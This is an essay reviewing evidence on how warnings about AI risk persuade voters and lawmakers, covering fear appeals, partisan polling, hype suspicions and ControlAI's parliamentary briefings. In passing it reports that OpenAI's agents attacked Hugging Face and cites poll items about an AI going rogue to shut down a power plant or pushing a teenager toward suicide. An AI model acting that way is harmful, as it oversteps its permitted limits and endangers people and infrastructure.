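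Other reviews are less favourable to fear. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded more than messages about the costs of failing to. The difference was tiny (a correlation of about 0.03), though, and messages about costs aren't necessarily frightening. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* found that road-safety messages frightened people without clearly changing how they drove. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that counted vaccinations found no difference.

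The evidence on health messages applies only partly to AI. A smoker can stop smoking, but a person who fears extinction from AI can't prevent it alone. Signing a petition helps only if enough others sign, politicians respond and the resulting law works, so that person has more reasons than the smoker to doubt the remedy.

The studies of AI messages contain no good evidence of backfire either. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised the average rating, which would have fallen if they had driven most readers to reject the idea of catastrophe. Some readers may still have moved the other way, and several people in Diffusion's British focus groups did scoff at what they heard. Executives' warnings also left conservatives in Engagious' July sessions unmoved. But people who scoff at a message may already have held that opinion, in which case the message failed to persuade them but did no harm.

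### Do reminders of death make people dismiss extinction warnings?

Trippenbach and colleagues draw a more specific reason to expect rejection from terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death by clinging to their self-esteem and worldview. On this account, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but trigger that defence, and most would dismiss it. They add that most people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress sound unrealistic, and that people engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

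In a typical test of the theory, some people write about their own death and others about a neutral subject such as watching television. Everyone then reads one essay praising their country and one criticising it. If the theory is right, people who wrote about death should favour the patriotic writer more strongly. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a moderate effect. But faults in the original studies carry over into a meta-analysis, and psychology journals of that period seldom published experiments that found no effect.

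The most prominent attempt to repeat one of the classic experiments, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook, Ebersole and colleagues, 2022), failed to reproduce the effect in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. The study tested whether advice from the original researchers makes a repeat more likely to succeed, but it couldn't answer that question because the effect didn't appear with or without the advice. Supporters of the theory criticised an early version of the analysis for including laboratories that had recruited too few people. The published version still found no effect.

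One failed replication doesn't refute the theory. But even if the theory is right about patriotic essays, it would need an extra step to explain why someone dismisses a warning about AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test that step.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also counts against the fear-of-death explanation. In the ranking test, messages about weapons of mass destruction and messages about children, a subject that focus groups linked to teenagers' deaths, both beat messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving both opinion and policy. They explain that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. Their explanation is good, but it implies that people respond to deaths they can picture, so fear of death itself would explain little.

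### Do warnings make people give up?

A fatalist believes the warning but concludes that acting is pointless. Fatalism is harder to notice than rejection of the warning, because a fatalist would look like a success in a survey that measures only concern.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured helplessness or resignation after people read a warning about AI. Several surveys come close:

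- University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) covers whether people feel they influence AI's development.
- Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.
- Verasight (2025) found that most Americans supported safety tests for new models and even a pause on advanced development, but only 28% were confident that the government could keep up.
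- Clearer Thinking, a website that studies how people reason, measured general concern about AI before and after showing people 16 possible worries, a design that can detect growing alarm but not growing resignation.

People in Trippenbach and colleagues' research also described AI as something that happens to them. Together, these findings suggest that many people feel powerless, and the fear-appeal model predicts that frightening messages fail with people who feel that way. The findings don't show that warnings caused the feeling, which could as easily come from employers installing the software without asking them. People's desire for more control and support for a pause also suggest that they haven't given up.

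The Harvard event is a rough test of whether alarming messages cause fatalism. After the talk, people's estimates of the danger rose, and so did strong support for making it a global priority. Fatalism would have raised the estimates but made people less interested in prevention. However, people can agree with a statement without committing to do anything.

The low score for extinction in the British trial is consistent with fatalism, but also with disbelief. Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action in that trial.

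A health study provides a design for a proper test. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, randomly assigned people in South America to three versions of an online course on preventing disease. One version described only the threat, one described the threat and then how to cope with it, and one reversed that order. A similar study on AI could have four groups. One would read Anna Reid's message alone, one would read it followed by a case where rules worked, such as the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, one would read the same case first, and one would read nothing. The researcher would then ask participants whether people like them could do anything to reduce the risk.

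### Do warnings advertise the product?

People who suspect hype reason that when a company says its technology might one day end humanity, listeners conclude that the technology must be extraordinarily powerful. On this view, investors then want a share of it, customers fear being left behind, and politicians discuss imaginary future machines instead of the products on sale.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made an influential version of this case in Scientific American in 2023, under a headline about "end-of-humanity hype". They attacked the evidence as well as the motive, writing that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics and that many of the results can't be reproduced. One of their examples was a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, an OpenAI model.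 Someone who agrees with Hanna and Bender will doubt that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

The suspicion that warnings about AI are hype was easier to hold in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another company with no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's technology.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable, at least of causing a catastrophe, which supports half of the advertising theory. For the theory to hold, readers would also have to become keener to use AI or invest in it. The May study measured how powerful people thought AI was and how they felt about it, which is relevant, but the article's main text doesn't report those results.

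Pollsters apparently haven't asked whether people think AI companies mean what they say when they warn about their own products. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they do. Those answers are judgements about the companies' motives, not about whether their warnings are true.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that nearly six in ten people agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. A majority can therefore accept an executive's alarming forecast, but 57% in the same survey thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment, so many of those who agreed with Amodei probably held that view already.

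Companies respond to the suspicion of hype partly by pointing to what they are willing to give up. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development, which would delay its own products. A sceptic can answer that having the option to pause is different from pausing, and that a slowdown might suit a company that is already ahead. Companies' political spending may be more informative. A fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly has $125 million, while Anthropic reportedly gave $20 million to a group that opposes the fund. These facts fit the suspicion better for some companies than for others.

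Safety advocates answer that the warnings are older than the products. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2007 essay, published 15 years before ChatGPT, as an early discussion of how badly people react to talk of extinction from AI. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many of those who warn today work for universities or non-profits and have nothing to sell. Companies also tend to hide their products' dangers, as tobacco firms did for decades.

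*Big bang, low bar* adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it, whether or not those warning about it are sincere. A self-interested warning can still be true, so the listener has to look at the reasons for it. That is sound advice, but it won't help a campaigner much with an audience that judges the speaker first.

A researcher could measure suspicion of hype by showing two groups the same warning from the same executive. One group would also read that he supports a law that would cost his company money, and the other that he is raising funds from investors. If the second group found him less sincere and became less concerned than the first, suspicion of hype would be an obstacle to persuasion.

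### Did concern about loss of control halve?

Some campaigners say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and take this as evidence that years of alarm have failed. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation.

The Seismic Foundation's survey took place once, in June 2025, so it can't show a fall on its own. The foundation's announcement of the results, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), describes a single survey of more than 10,000 people, so the 67% probably comes from another organisation's poll, which would have had its own question, answer options and sample.

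The foundation's staff don't describe a fall either. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing the foundation's survey and a 2023 British government survey as examples. A sharp fall would have been strong evidence for their argument that extinction warnings don't work, so they had good reason to mention one if their data showed it. Responses to the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control were also nearly the same in 2025 and 2026.

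Pollsters could get both numbers by counting answers differently, without anyone changing their mind. If 36% of people were very concerned and another 31% were somewhat concerned (invented figures), a pollster who combined the two groups would report 67%, while one who counted only the very concerned would report 36%.

The two surveys almost certainly asked different questions, and the claimed fall is probably due to that difference. Campaigners shouldn't repeat the claim unless someone can produce two polls with the same wording.

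## How Republicans, Democrats and independents respond

A campaigner who wants a divided Congress to pass a law needs to know where the parties' supporters differ and whether one message can persuade both groups.

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. The parties differ most over inequality, the environment and how much weight to give competition with China. Nobody appears to have run an experiment large enough to show whether the same message shifts Republicans' and Democrats' views by different amounts.

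### Agreement on rules, disagreement on priorities

In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competing with China this highly, and Democrats were more likely to do so for limiting environmental harm. The agreement is weak evidence of shared priorities, because people could call every goal important without giving anything up.

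Majorities in both parties still support AI safeguards when a question mentions a drawback or offers an alternative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll in which 1,002 voters had to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarises a September 2025 Gallup survey that asked about keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives results by party for the AI Policy Institute's question on reviewing advanced models before release.

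| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Put the public interest before innovation (Fox News, May) | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Formal review before wide release (AI Policy Institute, June) | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries (Fox News, May) | about 60% | 50% | about 40% |

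Both parties are on the same side of the AI Policy Institute's own review question, but they are 12 points apart. That gap is not negligible, although the institute's report has a chapter titled "Partisan differences are negligible". The parties take opposite sides only in the last row, which concerns how the United States should act abroad, not whether companies need rules.

Independents don't reliably fall between the parties. They matched Democrats on one Fox News question and Republicans on the Gallup question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, they were more pessimistic than either party about AI's overall effect on the country (46% negative, against 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans). But surveys interview few independents, so their figures are unstable. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* says 72% of independents in the spring survey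 thought government had done too little, while its later tables give 61% for the same survey. The centre's spring *AI Topline* counted 115 independents and the later tables counted 162, apparently because the later tables included people who hadn't answered the question about party. Even with 160 people, the margin of error is about 10 points.

### What happens when China enters the question

Politicians who oppose strict rules often argue that they would let China overtake the United States. Change Research, a polling firm, put that argument to 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. It asked them to choose whether they would rather have stricter rules for AI, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead in AI to China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter rules. (The firm's February survey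 of 1,741 voters dealt with how people expected AI to change their lives.)

Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them still chose the rules than rejected them. Swartz's article gives no percentages, so the split could be 45% to 40% or 60% to 30%. In March 2025 the firm asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority in each party wanted the rules. The slightly weaker description of Republicans in 2026 could reflect a real change, the mention of China, or loose writing.

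*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll with a less favourable result for advocates of regulation. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Trump's voters in particular valued keeping the lead. Politico asked about slowing down, whereas Change Research asked about stricter rules, which a person can want without wanting a slowdown.

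In the Gallup survey, which didn't mention a rival country, 79% of Republicans accepted safety rules even if they slowed development. That suggests Republicans object less to delay than to losing a race with China. The surveys differ in too many ways to prove this, but a pollster could test it by asking everyone the same question and naming China for a random half.

Republicans can still support regulation after hearing the arguments for and against it. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties favoured all five proposed domestic rules in the survey and an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Republicans who tell pollsters that they generally prefer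 the United States to act alone may still support a particular treaty.

### Different views are not different responses

All of these polls measure what partisans think already. Whether the same message moves them differently is a separate matter. Suppose that Anna Reid's advertisement goes to a random half of each party, and that support for mandatory safety tests without it is 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. (The figures are invented.)

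| What the message does | Democrats who saw it | Republicans who saw it | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally on both | 84% | 62% | +4 | +4 |
| Works better on Republicans | 82% | 66% | +2 | +8 |
| Pushes the parties apart | 86% | 54% | +6 | −4 |

A poll taken beforehand would show 80% support among Democrats and 58% among Republicans in all three cases. The 22-point gap might mean that Republicans are harder to persuade, or that they are the better audience because more of them remain unconvinced. The third row should worry a campaigner because, if the parties were equally large, the message would raise overall support by 1 point while turning the subject into a partisan fight.

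Finding out which row is true takes a large experiment. As with matching messengers to harms, reliably detecting a 4-point difference between two effects takes about 4,900 people in each of four groups, so this experiment would need about 9,800 from each party. Republicans made up 39% of Annenberg's summer sample. At that rate, a researcher who didn't recruit extra Republicans would need about 25,000 adults to get 9,800 of them.

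Smaller experiments can make a message appear to work on only one party when it works equally on both. If a message raises support by 4 points in both parties, an experiment with 500 people per group in each party would find a statistically significant effect in any one party only about a quarter of the time. More than a third of such experiments would therefore find a significant effect in one party but not the other.

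The evidence so far on how responses differ by party is limited. In the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons did better among Trump voters than among most other groups. In Engagious' July sessions, warnings from executives convinced liberals more than conservatives. The ranking test measured preference, and the July sessions involved only a few small groups.

### Naming the politician who supports a policy

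Few voters know much about AI policy, and people with no settled opinion can adopt the view of a politician they trust. A party cue, meaning information about which party or politician supports a position, might therefore move opinion more than any description of the harm. A researcher could test this by describing the same law to everyone, telling a random third that Donald Trump supports it, telling another third that a Democratic governor does, and naming no supporter to the rest. No such experiment on an AI policy appears to have been published, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

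ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) is relevant but doesn't test how messengers or frames shift views. In May, the advocacy group asked 750 Republican voters whether they would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 77% said yes, 9% said no and 14% were unsure. In the same month, about six in ten Republicans told Fox News that the United States should act independently of other countries on AI. Trump's name may have made an agreement acceptable to people who dislike international coordination, but ARI's question also described a specific agreement. In the ARI poll, 81% also said that the government should be able to delay an AI system's release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. That question didn't name Trump, so high support among these voters evidently didn't depend on him.

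The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal laws blocking state regulation of AI, came closer to a party-cue experiment. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, some in a national sample and others in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. All of those states except Michigan lean Republican. Chance decided what each respondent read about a candidate for Congress in their district:

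1. The candidate was either a Democrat or a Republican.
2. The candidate supported one of three things: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or faster permits for power generation for data centres.
3. The respondent said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Republican candidates who supported limiting state regulation lost a lot of support among voters of both parties in the 17 states where Trump did best. They lost none in the other states, and Republican-leaning voters in the most Democratic states favoured them.

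Toscano and Stone call these "genuine causal estimates", which is partly right. Randomisation makes it fair to compare stances, but respondents had to judge how much what they read changed their own vote. Graham and Coppock's experiments show that people often answer such questions by reporting which side they're on. A Trump voter who dislikes Democrats may say "less likely" about a Democratic candidate whatever the stance. There was also no group that read about a candidate with no position on AI. Toscano and Stone advise taking reported vote changes "with a grain of salt".

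The finding about Republican states also relies on small subgroups. Six combinations of party and stance, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state divide the sample into 36 groups, with an average of about 170 people in each. The researchers recruited heavily in five Republican-leaning states, so the groups for Democratic states must be smaller. With 170 people in each group, even a simple yes-or-no comparison could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 15 points.

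A messenger can also carry a party cue. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot tried to talk participants out of a misconception. Telling them beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. The experiment wasn't about AI policy, but it suggests that a professor whom Republicans take for a Democrat would still keep most of her effect on them.

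Republican voters get conflicting cues. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes a slowdown. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as opposing Trump's attempts to override state AI laws. In Illinois, the legislature almost unanimously supported a bill to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI despite a threat from Trump, according to Fortune (2026). A campaign could test DeSantis's name as well as Trump's, and the two might move Republicans' views in opposite directions.

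### Frames for conservatives and frames for liberals

No experiment appears to have compared, within each party, the messages campaigners often assume will move conservatives (family, faith, national sovereignty or the power of big technology companies) with those they assume will move liberals (inequality, bias or the environment). Polls do show which harms worry both parties. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on various areas over ten years. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, people said whether several outcomes were a high risk.

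| Harm | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Environment | Annenberg | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | Annenberg | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| Children's safety online | Annenberg | 66% | 57% | 9 |
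| Privacy | Annenberg | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Mental health | Annenberg | 52% | 46% | 6 |

Inequality and the environment divide the parties most. The environment scored highest in the British trial, so American campaigners who copy that result could pick one of the most partisan frames. But Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every row, including the one about children. Majorities of both parties are concerned about children, so calling that a conservative frame is misleading. None of this shows which message would change a Republican's mind.

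Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by politically recognisable people without naming the speakers. 60% agreed with Pope Leo that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment and a reverence for life, and 44% agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against the working man and serves "a rich and powerful elite". Fewer agreed with arguments for AI. Sam Altman's praise of faster scientific progress got 38% agreement and 18% disagreement, while the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got 32% agreement and 31% disagreement.

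Agreeing with the pope's statement commits people to very little, which may explain its lead as well as its religious tone does. Hawley's statement could have come from a left-wing union leader, and Democrats who agreed with it when his name was removed might not have if they had known he wrote it. The results are also nationwide and each covers a single statement, so they can't show that faith or hostility to elites works better on Republicans than talk of inequality does.

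The same survey is somewhat reassuring for campaigners who want to talk about loss of control. It found that 70% of voters thought AI companies should face major fines or penalties if AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% thought so if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was in most cases above the national average in the six states with larger samples, five of which lean Republican. However, the question was about punishing companies after a disaster, which is easier to support than accepting trade-offs to prevent one.

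*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* registers an experiment that may provide a more direct test, scheduled to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026. Participants will reflect on one side of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations working on different consequences of AI. The researchers also plan to measure support for policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The experiment varies how people think of themselves rather than the message they receive, but the results could show whether people who think about AI as workers want different things from people who think about it in some other role.

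### Whether AI risk is becoming a partisan issue

Fear of extinction has split along ideological lines since 2023, while the gap over regulation stayed about the same through the first half of 2026. The table shows four questions that pollsters asked twice.

| Repeated question | Earlier: left / right | Later: left / right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, 2023 and 2026) | 42% / 45% | 61% / 44% | −3 to 17 |
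| Government has done too little on AI (Annenberg, spring and summer 2026) | 77% / 53% | 80% / 58% | 24 to 22 |
| Oppose data centres nearby (Annenberg, same) | 57% / 39% | 69% / 54% | 18 to 15 |
| Expect a negative impact on the country (Annenberg, same) | 45% / 38% | 41% / 36% | 7 to 5 |

YouGov compares liberals with conservatives, while Annenberg compares Democrats with Republicans. Annenberg's figures are better evidence on change because it surveyed mostly the same people both times. Opposition to data centres rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Chance could easily account for the slight narrowing of all three gaps.

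But Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, before most of the public argument about slowing AI down. A YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The national total was similar in both polls, so if the gap really grew from 5 points to about 25, Republicans must have become less worried about speed. Trump's opposition to a slowdown would be an obvious cause. But the figures come from different pollsters, and neither has party figures for its own question on both dates.

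A Georgia poll offers a rough check on whether the partisan gap over regulation has grown too. In October, 82% of the state's Democrats and 61% of its Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to companies, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). That 21-point gap is almost the same as Annenberg's national one in July. The Georgia poll covered only one state and used a different question, but Republicans don't appear to be turning against regulation.

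Voters haven't yet decided which party is better on AI. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation divided the parties least, but the gap was still 65 points, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying she would have done better. The gaps on immigration and inflation were about 75 points. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI in September. In the AP-NORC poll a few weeks later, only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was.

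Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedies they propose, who speaks for them, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. Campaigners control some of these. Presenting AI as an environmental or racial-justice problem, or using a recognisably partisan spokesperson, places it in a dispute where voters already know their side. Economic concerns may also make AI partisan. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether parties can exploit AI depends on whom the public believes it will enrich and whom it will hurt.

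Battiston and colleagues' experiment suggests that campaigners may not gain from a partisan fight even if it brings attention, since most of the political statements tested lowered people's willingness to sign a petition. Pandemic restrictions show how quickly an issue can become partisan. They had broad support from both parties in the spring of 2020, but within months a person's party predicted their view fairly well.

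## How lawmakers respond

There is much less evidence about how lawmakers respond to messages about AI than about how voters do. The only large randomised experiment on AI messages to lawmakers appears to date from 2021, and it measured whether American state legislators clicked on a link about AI, not whether they changed their minds. The rest of the evidence is mostly surveys of politicians and campaigners' accounts of their own work.

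### Why results for voters may not carry over

A message to a lawmaker usually reaches an assistant first, who may have no time for it, whereas participants in an online experiment are paid to read a message to the end. An argument that goes through staff also has to make sense when an assistant repeats it to the lawmaker. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes that members of Britain's House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress in about nine months, but staff at more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*.

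Lawmakers also have to consider how others will react to their votes. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own state. Lobbyists also compete for their attention. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) quotes a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says she and other lawmakers compare notes to find out whether lobbyists are telling them all the same things. A legislator could fully believe a warning about AI and still vote against the bill because her party, her donors or an employer in her district opposes it.

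Surveys of lawmakers are hard to run. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices (about 2%) took part. None were from California or Texas, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. People who answer a questionnaire about AI are presumably more interested in it than those who don't. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could reliably detect only party gaps of about 26 points or more, so its findings of agreement are weak evidence that the parties agree.

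### A story or a fact sheet

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, avoided the low response rate by measuring what offices did with an email instead of asking them questions. Their preregistered experiment worked like this:

1. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, which was nearly all of them.
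2. Chance decided whether an office received a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank. The last group was the comparison group.
3. Chance also decided whether the email emphasised technological competition or ethics. Three kinds of content and two frames made six emails.
4. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators in December.
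5. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to read more, or registered for the webinar or attended it.

One of the stories was about growing competition with China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 comparison offices engaged, a story would raise that to about 13, and if 1 in 100 did, to about 1.3.

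Schiff and Schiff found no clear difference in effectiveness between stories and expert information, though they conclude that the two are equally effective. Each kind of content went to roughly 2,400 offices. If the comparison rate was 10%, an experiment of that size probably could not detect a difference between stories and facts of less than about 2.7 percentage points, or a fifth more clicks for one of them. The result still counts against the common assumption that a technical subject calls for technical material.

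The ethical and economic frames also did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. Offices engaged more when their legislature had more staff and resources, and when their state had not yet legislated on AI.

A click shows only that an email caught someone's attention, possibly an assistant's rather than the legislator's. The experiment did not measure whether legislators' views changed. The comparison email linked to the think tank's own website, which is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest, so curiosity may explain part of the 34%. All six emails came from the same organisation, so the experiment did not compare messengers, and it did not test frames about extinction, jobs or harm to children.

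The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI was a novelty in most statehouses. No one appears to have published a replication since. Repeating it with new frames and several senders would be fairly cheap, because it needs only a mailing list and a way to count clicks.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so they are a useful record of how politicians reacted to a sudden change in the technology.

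Across both surveys, 83% of respondents expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, 64% expected weaker data security and 59% expected more political polarisation. 48% expected job losses in their own community, while 17% expected gains.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
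| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rise in support for regulation is far larger than chance would produce, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. The officials probably changed for the same reasons as everyone else, since public concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys over nearly the same months. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences in that year. These figures are also three years old and predate Trump taking sides on AI.

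The same researchers found that Republican and Democratic officials mostly expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to address them. Republican officials may therefore object to the proposed policies, so describing the harms differently may not persuade them. More than half of the officials (52%) said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests many would accept a briefing.

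### Briefing British parliamentarians on extinction

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez of ControlAI briefed over 70 members of the British Parliament and of the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. She ended by asking them to support a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and about one in three did.

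She found that when she said "AI poses an extinction risk" on her own authority, parliamentarians asked "How so?", and she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she began with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handed over the list of signatories. Some parliamentarians suspected the executives on the list of hyping their products. She replied that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had given up millions of dollars in equity to speak about them too. Others were defeatist, pointing out that governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. She answered that this was a reason to act before the technology was released.

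By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, after more than 160 meetings. lgonza puts the success rate at 48.5% among lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before meeting its staff. The assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, who disclose that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

These numbers are impressive for a team of about three, but they don't show how many lawmakers changed their minds because of the briefings. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting on AI are probably more curious or worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Neither account gives the number of lawmakers ControlAI approached. If it was 1,000 (an invented figure), 160 meetings with a 48.5% success rate would mean the briefings succeeded with about 8% of those approached.

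Some lawmakers would also have signed without a briefing. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, about 78 signed afterwards, which leaves about 47 who signed without a meeting or before it started. Nobody knows how many of the 78 would have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement. The list of supporters on ControlAI's website includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who probably didn't need an introduction to the subject.

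It is debatable how much lawmakers risked by signing. lgonza calls it a high-commitment request, and there is some basis for that, since only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI when the campaign began. García Martínez says that people had told ControlAI no lawmaker would accept such strong wording. But the wording is careful, and signing committed nobody to a vote. The sentence about extinction reports what Nobel laureates, scientists and executives have said. Another says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and in the last, signatories ask Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A member of the governing party could sign it as a request to keep that promise, and an opposition member as a complaint that the government had broken it.

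Many signatories also had little to lose with voters, because about half of the 93 from Westminster sat in the House of Lords, whose members don't face election. The other 32 of the 125 signatories sat in the devolved legislatures, so only about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. lgonza ranks ControlAI among the fastest of nine British campaigns, but another of the nine, for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year.

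The briefings also do not show that extinction, which came last in the ranking test of the American public, is the best frame for lawmakers. No lawmaker heard a version about jobs or children, and a briefing with time for questions is very different from a sentence on a screen. Lawmakers may also have their own reasons for responding. Luciana Berger, the member of the Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that superintelligence is a global threat. She also complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese AI models and called for investment in British ones.

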